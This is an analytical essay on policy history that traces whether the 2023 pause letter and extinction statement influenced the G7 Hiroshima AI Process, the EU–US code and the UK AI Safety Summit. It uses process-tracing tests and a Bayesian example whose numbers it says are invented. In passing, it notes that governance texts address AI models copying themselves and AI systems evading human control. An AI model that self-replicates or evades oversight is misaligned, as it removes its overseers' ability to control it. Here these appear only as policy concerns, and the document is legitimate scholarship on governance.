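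Some of his evidence counts against the officials' claim of continuity. He calculated that only 2.5 percent of the sentences in Japan's April 2022 AI strategy were about governance, compared with 24 percent in Britain's strategy and 65 percent in an EU white paper. The comparison is rough because the documents had different purposes. Still, before ChatGPT, AI governance was evidently a specialty of a few Japanese officials rather than a priority of the whole government. This makes it less likely that Japan would have pushed for a new G7 process in 2023 without some recent shock.

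The cultural argument is less secure. Ichikawa has been developing it since at least 2021, and national attitudes are too broad to explain precisely what a few officials did in one spring. It is also complicated by his 2023 working paper, in which he wrote that when MIC first called for AI principles in 2015, its officials had in mind a very distant future that included the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. At first they imagined principles similar to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

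According to the same paper, anxiety about AGI around 2015 started the international discussion of AI principles, which Japan took to the G7 in 2016 and which led to the OECD AI Principles in 2019. Officials turned to more immediate problems as they came to see AGI as distant. If this history is right, fear of superhuman AI helped put AI governance on the G7's agenda, but seven years before the pause letter.

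## Did the extinction statement change the process after it began?

The same officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting began the Hiroshima AI Process on 30 May. The June slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications show that they worked out how to proceed and reviewed discussions at the OECD. They would have had to do both even if nobody had published the extinction statement that day.

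上河辺 dates this first meeting to 31 May, a day later than MIC does. If the later date is right, the officials could have read the extinction statement before they met. That would make little difference, because Japan's communications minister had already announced the meeting and its subjects on 26 May. The statement could still have influenced what the officials wrote over the following months.

### What officials were planning in June

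MIC's slides, dated 28 June, set out steps for the rest of the year. Members would fill in a questionnaire, and the working group would review the answers and sort out the main issues at a second meeting, which took place on 5 July. Between autumn and the end of the year, officials would write a first draft of the results and negotiate a version that ministers could approve.

The slides refer only to "results" and don't specify a code of conduct or any other kind of text. Takamura, an MIC official, was a little more specific that day at the ministry panel meeting where a member asked about artificial general intelligence. According to the minutes, he expected the G7 to agree mainly on principles, after which the OECD AI Principles would be revised and Japan would work out the practical details in its own guideline.

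In October the G7 published a much more detailed code for AI developers, which covers testing models for weapons risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If Takamura's remark reflected the plan in late June, four weeks after the extinction statement, the plan changed after that. Officials may have been slow to act on the statement, but a later event would explain the change more easily.

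### What the members said worried them

Japan sent the questionnaire to the G7 members in June and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The governments therefore replied within weeks of the extinction statement, so their answers are a good place to look for any effect it had on their priorities.

A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the OECD had asked the G7 members' digital ministers about the top risks and benefits of AI (openparliament.ca). The OECD published the results on 7 September 2023 in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. 上河辺 reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, and that most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. The witness listed the same three risks in the same order, followed by bias and discrimination.

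Neither account mentions extinction, weapons or loss of control over AI, so evidently none of these was a leading concern for the group as a whole. A government could still have put one of them further down its list, where a summary of the leading answers would omit it.

The questionnaire may have steered members towards familiar subjects. The ministers later described the exercise as based on the priorities in the leaders' communiqué, and the five topics the leaders had listed included disinformation and intellectual property. But most members also named privacy, which was not on the list, so they were able to raise a concern the leaders had left out. Their own regulators were already working on it. On 21 June the G7's data protection authorities had issued a joint statement on generative AI, insisting that developers comply with existing privacy law.

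The ministers' summary of the OECD report lists "security and safety" last among six areas of concern. Its position probably means little, because the ministers weren't ranking the items. The list begins with transparency, although disinformation was the risk everybody named. The phrase is broad enough to cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to an engineered pandemic.

### The American outline behind the September statement

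The ministers met online on 7 September to approve their interim results. The meeting ran from 20:00 to 21:00 Tokyo time, according to a summary from Japan's Cabinet Office. With seven countries, the EU and two international organisations on the call, an hour was too short to write the text, so it must have been drafted beforehand.

In their September statement, the G7 ministers promised guiding principles and an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They also listed ten principles that the final text "could include", but named no severe risk in any of them. When they described the new dangers in general terms, they wrote of risks to "individuals, society and democratic values".

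They did call a code of conduct "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", which sounds a little like the extinction statement's "global priority". But "priority" is a common word in diplomatic statements, and here it referred to the need for a code, which they justified by the rapid improvement of the technology.

Most of the ten principles have a clear source other than the extinction statement. On 21 July, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments on AI safety. The Washington Times (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined them on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

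The text of the July commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It has eight headings, and all of them have a counterpart among the ministers' ten principles. (Red-teaming, in the first row, means having people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

| White House commitments, 21 July | G7 ministers' draft principles, 7 September |
|---|---|
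| Internal and external red-teaming | Safety measures before release |
| Sharing information among companies and governments | Sharing information among developers, governments, civil society and academia |
| Cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards | The same |
| Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | Finding and reducing weaknesses after release |
| Watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated material | The same |
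| Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The same |
| Research on risks to society | Research on risks to society, the environment and safety |
| Using advanced AI on society's greatest challenges | Using advanced AI on the world's greatest challenges |
| No separate heading | Risk management plans, with privacy and governance policies |
| No separate heading | International technical standards |

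Both texts also ask for public reports on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", an awkward phrase that two groups are very unlikely to have come up with separately. The US government had announced in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", and less than seven weeks later the G7 ministers committed to writing one.

The ministers left out the part of the American text closest to the extinction statement, which had been published three months earlier. The first White House heading mentions testing for "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", along with misuse and risks to society. The ministers' version keeps only the risks to society. They may have cut the rest for brevity, since each draft principle is only a line long, but governments newly alarmed about catastrophe would probably have kept the reference to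 biological dangers.

### Weapons and self-copying models in the October code

The code of conduct of 30 October is the earliest known G7 text on AI to name chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, and also the earliest to mention AI systems that copy themselves. The G7 leaders welcomed the code and the guiding principles that day, so the date would be the same if the principles also mentioned these dangers. In their own short statement, the leaders mentioned only a general need to manage risks and protect individuals, society and democratic values.

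The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists dangers under the first of its eleven actions, in which the G7 asks developers to identify and reduce risks before and after they release a system. It gives the dangers in the same order as the White House commitments, then adds two more.

| Danger | White House, July | G7 code, October |
|---|---|---|
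| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" |
| How AI could help people get weapons | It could "lower barriers to entry" | The same words, with "including for non-state actors" added |
| Cyberattacks | "Vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | The same words |
| Control of machinery | "The capacity to control physical systems" | The same words, plus interference with critical infrastructure |
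| Self-copying | Models that "make copies of themselves" | Much the same, plus "training other models" |
| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | The same, plus breaches of the law, including privacy law |
| Harm to democracy | Not in this list | Threats to democratic values and human rights, including through disinformation |
| Chain reactions | Not in this list | An event that could affect "up to an entire city" |

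The G7's drafters were clearly working from the American text. Both versions of the cyberattack item end with the same long reminder that such abilities can be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The White House wrote of weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", and the G7 code has the same words without the comma after "design", the sort of slip people make when they copy and edit.

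The code's wording contains another leftover from the White House commitments. Because the code is guidance from governments, it mostly uses "should" for what organisations are expected to do. But in the sentence that introduces the list of dangers, organisations "commit to devote attention" to them, and the paragraph after the list refers to "organizations making these commitments". That wording suits promises made by companies, but it is odd in a document that no company had a part in adopting.

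The rest of the code also borrows from the July commitments. Under the code, developers should protect unreleased model weights with the care they give their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and consider "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. Both phrases come from the commitments. The commitments are unlikely to have been based on the code, because in July the OECD was still compiling the questionnaire results on which the G7 meant to base its draft.

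### Did the word "nuclear" come from the extinction statement?

The G7 added "nuclear" to the American list, which already included chemical, biological and radiological threats. Security policy usually groups these four threats together as CBRN, so officials would naturally have added the missing one. The addition is therefore weak evidence that the extinction statement influenced the G7, even though the statement compares AI with nuclear war.

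The code and the extinction statement also mention nuclear dangers for different reasons. The code covers the risk that AI might help somebody build a nuclear weapon. The statement uses nuclear war as a comparison to show how seriously the world should take AI, and it doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. The same difference applies to the code's biological risks and the statement's pandemics.

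The item on chain reactions comes closer to describing a catastrophe, and it isn't in the White House list. But the largest harm it describes is to a city, a field of activity or a community, which is far short of human extinction. Nobody has said publicly who proposed the item.

The code does contain one fairly strong prohibition, which is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". On a generous reading, this could apply to a system that threatened humanity. But the same sentence covers systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or promote crime, and the code has no test for when a risk is substantial, so developers have to judge that themselves.

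### The US government, the companies or the statement?

The code's passage on weapons and self-copying almost certainly comes directly from the White House commitments. The wording alone is strong evidence. *Generative AI: Global Governance and the Risk-based Approach* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023), a report written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe and published a month after the code, also supports this. It says the principles and the code were "based on EU and US drafts". The report gives no source for this claim, but the claim matches the texts well. The list of dangers is American, while the repeated references to human rights and to "placement on the market", a stock phrase in EU product law, look European.

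It also fits a warning in June from Jitsuzumi, a member of MIC's panel, that France, Germany and Italy tended to act together in the G7, so that with the EU they effectively had four votes to Japan's one. Japan ran the process, but others apparently supplied much of the code's text.

It is harder to separate the US government's influence from the companies'. The White House presented the document as the companies' commitments, but a government that wanted an international code had good reason to influence the wording. "Red-teaming" and "model weights" are terms used by people who build these systems. National security is more a government's concern, though the labs talk about it too. Drafts showing who first proposed the line on self-replication would help, but none is known to be public.

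The extinction statement could have influenced the process indirectly, through the White House. It came out 52 days before the companies made their commitments to the White House, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed it. The Washington Times reported that the companies made their promises "amid growing fears that the emerging tech may wreak havoc", and that the administration wanted to be seen acting on the danger. The statement, with its famous signatories, had surely added to those fears. If it made the White House more eager for commitments, or the companies more willing to accept tests for severe risks, it contributed something to the G7 code.

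However, the same executives had other ways to make the same point. Altman and Amodei had met Biden in May, before the statement, and all three presumably held their views before signing it. Their worries could therefore have led to both the statement and the commitments, without one causing the other. US policy work had also begun before either of the 2023 warnings. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, describes the commitments as following other White House announcements in May and the government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published six months before the commitments.

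The statement may have made the commitments somewhat easier to obtain, but there is no good evidence that they would have been missing or much different without it. An account from a negotiator could provide some. For now, the simpler explanation is that people in the labs and the US government already wanted to test for these dangers.

The pause letter may also have had a small influence here. The commitments apply to models more powerful than any then released and list GPT-4 first among the examples, and the letter had also used GPT-4 as its threshold. But GPT-4 was an obvious benchmark in mid-2023, and the White House used it to decide which future models needed testing, while the letter used it to decide which to halt. The G7 did not adopt the threshold. Its code covers "the most advanced AI systems" without naming a model as a benchmark.

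### The timing of the British summit

Britain held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, immediately after the G7 published the code. The G7 leaders wrote on 30 October that they looked forward to the summit. The *AI for Good Impact Report*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes it as the first global meeting of governments and companies on reducing the risks of AI. As the summit's host and a G7 member, Britain had a motive and an opportunity that autumn to have the code address severe risks.

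This could help explain why the dangers the ministers had left out in September were back in October, but not the wording, which had been public since 21 July. The October date can be explained without the summit, because a timetable the Cabinet Office drew up before the September meeting already included a video conference of G7 leaders in the autumn. A simpler possibility is that officials had always meant to fill in the details after September, and took the American list when they got to testing.

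The timetable also included a session on 9 October at a UN internet forum in Kyoto, where companies, academics and civil society groups could comment, and the European Commission ran a survey that month. Participants in either could have asked for severe risks to be added. The Centre on Regulation in Europe's survey answers were about other subjects, mostly adapting the EU's risk-based approach and making different countries' rules compatible. Malgieri and Kamath, who reprinted those answers, thought that mainly people in the technology industry talked about existential risk, while academics and activists worried about democracy and human rights. If they were right, consultation outside the industry was unlikely to bring the extinction statement's concerns into the process.

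### What the December framework added

The G7 ministers completed the year's work on 1 December with a framework that combines the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code and a set of joint projects. The ministers extended the eleven principles for developers to everyone involved with AI, including users, as far as each principle could apply to them.

The ministers also added a twelfth principle, on using AI responsibly. It encourages people to improve their own and others' understanding of AI, including how it can make some risks worse. The only such risk it names is disinformation, the danger every member had named in June and the main subject of the joint projects. The framework still covered severe risks because it included the code. But the ministers, who were free to choose what to add six months after the extinction statement, added nothing about those risks.

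### What became of severe risks in 2025 and 2026

During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether companies were following the voluntary code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire for companies that summer. The questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), refers companies to the code's list of dangers and asks how they identify them. It therefore at least prompts companies to write about weapons and self-copying models, which are on that list.

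The OECD opened the reporting framework for general use in February 2025. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes the framework's seven themes, including risk identification, security, governance, labelling of AI-generated content and benefits for humanity. Severe risks fall under the first theme and have no separate theme of their own. The OECD found that organisations assessed risks in various ways, from adversarial testing to expert review.

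Participation is voluntary and still fairly small. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed reports from 20 organisations. By May 2026, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US nonprofit and partner of the process, had counted 25. The first 17 reports, published in April 2025, included those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as several telephone companies and a preparatory school. Few of these organisations build models that could plausibly help anybody make a weapon.

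The political side of the process has grown faster. The Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024, had 66 members by March 2026. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the group's first in-person meeting, held in Tokyo in February 2025. Over two days, delegates presented their national AI policies, visited a company and a research institute, and discussed opportunities, risks and global governance. The ministry's account does not mention weapons, loss of control or extinction, though a short official summary would probably leave out any sharp disagreement.

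Meanwhile, the G7 also began using the process to help businesses trust AI enough to use it. In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" with a roadmap for adopting the technology, and cited the Hiroshima work as a way to build trust. MIC's June 2026 guide to the reporting framework includes a chapter on a Canadian toolkit that helps small and medium-sized companies adopt AI in line with the process.

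In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy was still asking the G7 governments for an obligation to shut down AI systems that evade human control. Such an obligation would be closer to the concerns behind the extinction statement than the code of conduct, which does not include one.

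## How much can the order of events prove?

The extinction statement cannot have prompted the G7 leaders' order of 20 May 2023, because it came out ten days later. Dates can rule out an explanation in this way, but they do very little to support one. The pause letter came before the leaders' order, but so did ChatGPT, GPT-4, Italy's ban and many events that had nothing to do with AI.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that a causal claim has three parts, namely that one event happened, that another happened later, and that the first helped bring about the second. A chronology covers only the first two. To establish the third, he argues, a researcher needs evidence about the steps in between. Here, that could be evidence that a minister read the letter and asked for a paragraph on generative AI.

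### Four tests for evidence from a single case

We can't observe what would have happened in the spring of 2023 without the letter, and one Hiroshima summit is too few cases for statistical comparison. Political scientists study such cases with process tracing. For each explanation, they work out what should have happened at every step if that explanation were true, then check this against the record. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts the evidence into four tests, building on categories from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to establish it.

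| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Evidence from this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | A Japanese minister linked ChatGPT with the G7 12 days after the letter came out |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The extinction statement came out after the leaders' order |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, but still possible | The leaders' text repeats odd phrases from the ministers' text |
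| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | The mid-April draft comes closest, but falls well short |

On 10 April, Taro Kono said the G7 should issue a message on AI technologies including ChatGPT. His remark is weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because if it had alerted governments to the subject, we would expect ministers to start talking about it around that time. But Italy had just taken ChatGPT offline, and Sam Altman was in Tokyo that day, so the remark would not be surprising even without the letter.

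An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, and here the test is whether the warning came before the leaders' order. The extinction statement fails because it came afterward. The pause letter passes, having come out 52 days before the communiqué, but its timing provides almost no support for the claim that it was a cause. Mahoney explains that passing a hoop test provides more support when the test is harder to pass. In one of his examples, women's high literacy in the Indian state of Kerala supports the claim that they have relatively high status, because such literacy rates are unusual in poor regions. AI news stories from before 20 May 2023 were common, so the pause letter's test was easy to pass.

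A smoking gun is evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. The best one in this case is the odd phrasing that the G7 leaders' text shares with their ministers' text, which is evidence of a link within the G7. No similar trace of the letter is known in any G7 text. Its absence is only weak evidence against the letter's influence, because diplomats seldom publish a record of where their phrases came from. Mahoney points out that failing to find a smoking gun matters more when such evidence is common.

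A full set of dated drafts with each government's comments might settle whether the letter prompted the passage on generative AI. It could show that the passage was complete before the letter came out, or that an official added it afterwards and gave the letter as the reason. The Yomiuri Shimbun's April report gives only a second-hand description of one draft. That draft already included a request for the OECD to analyse AI policies, so part of the later passage may have been there by then. But the draft dates from after the letter, so it can't show what officials had written before the letter came out.

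Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same evidence can be strong or weak depending on one's assumptions. Even the conclusion that the extinction statement fails the hoop test depends on the reasonable assumption that no G7 official had seen or heard of the text in advance.

### GPT-4 as a common cause

Mahoney uses a well-known example from the philosophy of science, in which a barometer predicts the weather without causing it. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. The needle moves first, so someone who knew only the order of events might conclude that the barometer caused the storm.

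GPT-4 could have prompted both the pause letter and the Hiroshima AI Process. OpenAI released it on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter. The letter is clearly connected to GPT-4, because its signatories used the model as the threshold for their proposed pause. GPT-4's connection with the G7 is less well documented. Two Japanese officials listed its release among the events that started the Hiroshima AI Process, but they did so in 2025 and also listed ChatGPT.

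ChatGPT is probably the better candidate for a common cause. Japan's ruling party set up its AI team in response to ChatGPT on 3 February, well before GPT-4 or the letter came out, so at least some of Japan's interest in generative AI did not depend on either.

A common cause doesn't rule out the letter having an effect, though, because a letter can still influence ministers who are already worried about the same technology. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have influenced the G7 both directly and by provoking a letter that then influenced some of its members.

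Comparing governments that had encountered only ChatGPT or only the letter can help separate the effects of the two. In February and most of March, Japanese politicians were reacting to ChatGPT before the letter was published. The opposite case would be a G7 government that showed no interest in ChatGPT until the letter came out. No such government is known, and by April it would have been hard to find one that had encountered the letter but not ChatGPT.

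### Was the letter too late to affect the drafts?

The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported on the ministers' draft on 20 April, 29 days after the date printed on the letter and 22 days after its publication. The letter could still have influenced a text that was circulating by then, because politicians may need no more than three weeks to react to a public appeal.

Some politicians responded faster than that in 2023. The 12 members of the European Parliament published their statement about the letter 19 days after it came out. In June, a British government press release mentioned the extinction statement eight days after the statement was published. A G7 declaration takes longer, because seven countries and the EU have to accept every sentence. Even so, the negotiators in Takasaki were still changing the wording on AI governance in the last days of April.

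The mid-April draft therefore doesn't rule out the letter as a cause. The argument from lead time is stronger against the claim that the letter put AI governance on the agenda at all, since that theme was probably public in February. The argument would also apply to generative AI if someone found a draft from before 29 March that already singled it out.

### Speeding up a plan that already existed

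A cause can change a plan without creating it. Suppose officials had been planning a modest forum on generative AI for the autumn, and public alarm led their governments to turn it into a leaders' project with results due in December. The G7 would then have discussed generative AI even without the letter, but the letter would still be part of the reason the discussion took the form it did.

Whatever the cause, a ministers' plan for talks became an order from heads of government between April and May. In an article for The Hindu, Krishna Ravi Srinivas of RIS, a New Delhi think tank, judged that AI had never before received so much importance in such a forum. He wrote that the leaders' communiqué had started the process, and he did not mention the pause letter.

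To show that the letter sped up the G7's plan or moved it to a higher level, one would need to know what the plan was before the letter. A document from early March that gave a later date for talks, or assigned them to junior officials, would provide the comparison, but no such document is known. Without one, the claim that the letter hurried the G7 is hard to prove or refute, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence for it.

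In a note he added to his article in 2019, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. Evidence for one therefore doesn't always count against another. The ruling party's white paper makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused Japan to act, but it is almost no help in judging whether the letter made European ministers more impatient.

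### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. It makes the reasoning behind the four tests more explicit and treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. Nobody has measured the numbers below, which are used only to illustrate how the conclusion depends on them.

The claim to test is that the letter was necessary for the item on generative AI, meaning that the ministers would not have included it otherwise. Start at even odds, so the claim has a probability of 0.5. Then consider two facts about the G7 texts:

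- **Official silence:** The texts don't mention the letter. Diplomats often leave out their inspirations, so give this a probability of 0.6 if the letter was necessary. If it wasn't, they had even less reason to mention it, so say 0.95.
- **The list of topics:** If the letter was necessary, we would expect the G7's five topics to include at least one of the letter's more distinctive concerns, such as control of very powerful systems. They don't, so give the list a probability of 0.3. Ministers thinking mainly about ChatGPT would be more likely to produce it, so say 0.7.

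For each possibility, multiply the starting probability by the probabilities of the two facts:

- If the letter was necessary: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09
- If it was not: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.3325

The updated probability is the first result's share of the total, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.3325), or about 21%.

This is too low if the two facts aren't independent, and they probably aren't. They come from the same texts, and the diplomatic caution that kept the letter out could also have kept its more alarming concerns off the list. Multiplying the probabilities would then count that caution twice. Using only the list is safer and gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), or 30%.

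Other inputs lead to quite different answers:

| Starting probability | Probability of the list if the letter was necessary | Probability of the list if it was not | Result using the list alone | Result using both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 21% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 63% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 42% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 39% |

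The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A reader who was already fairly sure the letter was important would still think it more likely than not that the letter was necessary. The last row is for a reader who thinks diplomats would have produced the same bland list whatever had prompted them, in which case the list is not evidence either way.

A single good document would matter more than any of the evidence above. Suppose a search of one government's files had a 20% chance of finding a note crediting the letter if the letter was necessary, and a 1% chance if it wasn't. Finding the note would raise the probability that the letter was necessary from 30% to about 90%, while not finding it would lower the probability only to about 26%. Because the search is a smoking-gun test of this kind, archives would help more than further argument about the published texts.

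The 30% also excludes the possibility that the letter influenced the G7 without being necessary, for example by hurrying it or making some members keener.

### What would have happened without the letter, ChatGPT or Japan?

By Mahoney's test, if the letter was necessary for the G7 item, it must also have been necessary for any intermediate step that was enough to produce the item. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's decision to have the leaders discuss generative AI comes close to being such a step, because Japan proposed the agenda and wrote the drafts. He had publicly confirmed the decision by 20 April.

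Kishida would probably have made that decision without the letter. His party's white paper was nearly finished before the letter appeared, and Altman's visit and Italy's ban had known causes other than the letter. This isn't conclusive, because the other members had to agree and the letter may have made some of them more willing. But they had no obvious reason to refuse to discuss a product that Italy had just banned.

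Without the letter, the 12 members of the European Parliament would presumably not have published their statement in the form they did, and perhaps nobody in Takasaki would have argued against a pause. The leaders might also have felt less urgency when they met three weeks later. But they would still have felt some, because Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's Senate testimony also put AI's dangers in the news that May.

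Much more would have changed without ChatGPT. The ruling party would have had no reason to set up its team when it did, and Italy would have had no chatbot to ban. The letter might never have been written, or might have come later and attracted fewer readers. Japan and the OECD would probably still have raised AI governance and interoperability at Takasaki, because that work did not depend on chatbots.

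Other companies had similar language models, so even without ChatGPT, one of them might have released a popular chatbot a few months later. The G7 could then have taken up generative AI in 2024, under Italy's presidency.

The effect of a different presidency is harder to judge. If another country had chaired the G7 in 2023, the process would have had a different name, perhaps placed less emphasis on interoperability, which Japan favoured, and might have been left to ministers. Generative AI would very likely have come up anyway, because the EU and the United States were adding it to their own joint work that spring.

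### The EU–US code of conduct

On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out, the EU and the United States announced a voluntary code at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission promised a draft "within weeks". Going by the dates alone, the code looks like a response to the statement.

News agencies mentioned the warnings in their reports. Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) mentions as background that some people compared AI's risks to those of pandemics or nuclear war. An Associated Press story in The Independent says the technology was triggering warnings about risks to humanity. The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), an AFP report, quotes the extinction statement.

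The officials in these reports gave other reasons. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, spoke of the "fierce urgency" to act and of the gap between a technology's arrival and the laws that govern it. Vestager wanted a code in place until the EU's AI rules took effect, which was still years away. In *EU-US plan for global AI code of conduct unveiled*, Hersey (2023) reports her saying that generative AI such as ChatGPT had brought "a seismic change". AFP also mentioned Western fears that China could set the global standards.

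The AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) gives recent developments in generative AI as a reason for closer cooperation. The two sides agreed to especially emphasize generative AI in their existing work on AI risk, which would complement the Hiroshima AI Process. They had already produced a list of 65 AI terms, and they planned a catalogue of existing and emerging risks. The section mentions neither extinction nor the code of conduct. Officials must have negotiated the joint text before the extinction statement came out, but the code may have been a late addition, so the extinction statement could still have influenced the code.

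Two signatories of the extinction statement were at the meeting. AFP reported that Altman took part in the talks, and the European Commission (2023) listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic on a panel about large AI models with Vestager and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They could have raised the danger of extinction there, but the reasons officials gave publicly were still about generative AI and the wait for legislation.

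The pause letter could also have influenced the Luleå meeting. In their April statement about the letter, the 12 members of the European Parliament had asked the council to use its next meeting, in Luleå, to agree on a preliminary agenda for a world summit on AI. The AI section of the joint statement contains no such agenda, so the council seems not to have acted there on the clearest known request to follow from the letter.

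Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* reports that the finished code was to go to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal. It may therefore have become one of the EU and US drafts that reportedly contributed to the G7's own code that October, so it is not a fully independent comparison with the Hiroshima AI Process.

### The British AI Safety Summit

Britain's government did connect its AI initiative with the extinction statement. When it announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, it wrote that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity. It didn't name the statement, but its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons leaves little doubt that it meant this one.

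| | Hiroshima AI Process | EU–US code of conduct | British AI Safety Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order or announcement | 20 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 | 7 June 2023 |
| Timing relative to the extinction statement | 10 days before | 1 day after | 8 days after |
| Stated reasons | Generative AI's growing prominence | Generative AI and the wait for laws | The speed of AI development and the need for international cooperation |
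| Risk language | Disinformation, copyright and transparency | Risks of generative AI, in general terms | "The most significant risks", including those of frontier systems |
| Reference to expert warnings | None in the communiqué | None in the joint statement's AI section | The warning of the previous week |

The British announcement shows that a G7 government could refer to a warning within days, which makes the G7's failure to mention the pause letter slightly stronger evidence against the letter's influence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a government can write its own press release, while a communiqué needs every member's agreement. The extinction statement was also much easier for a government to endorse than a letter demanding a moratorium.

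The reference still doesn't prove that the statement caused the summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May, six days before the statement. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes the purpose as joint action on safety and the right approach to governance. The Independent quotes the meeting's joint statement, which covers risks from disinformation to "existential threats". So the government was already discussing danger to humanity with three people who would soon sign the extinction statement. It may have planned the summit for other reasons and then cited the warning because it was recent and famous.

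ChatGPT may be a common cause here too. Perrigo (2025) writes in *Ground zero for AI safety* that the Downing Street meeting came six months after ChatGPT's "blockbuster release". The Hiroshima summit also took place before Britain announced its own summit, and the British government presented its plans as building on recent G7 discussions. It wrote that the G7's members had been united in wanting a shared approach to AI. Hiroshima may therefore have helped bring about the British summit.

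The British summit and the Hiroshima AI Process drew different complaints. A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, reported criticism of the summit's "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The Japanese panel members who complained about the Hiroshima AI Process in June wanted it to focus less on ChatGPT.
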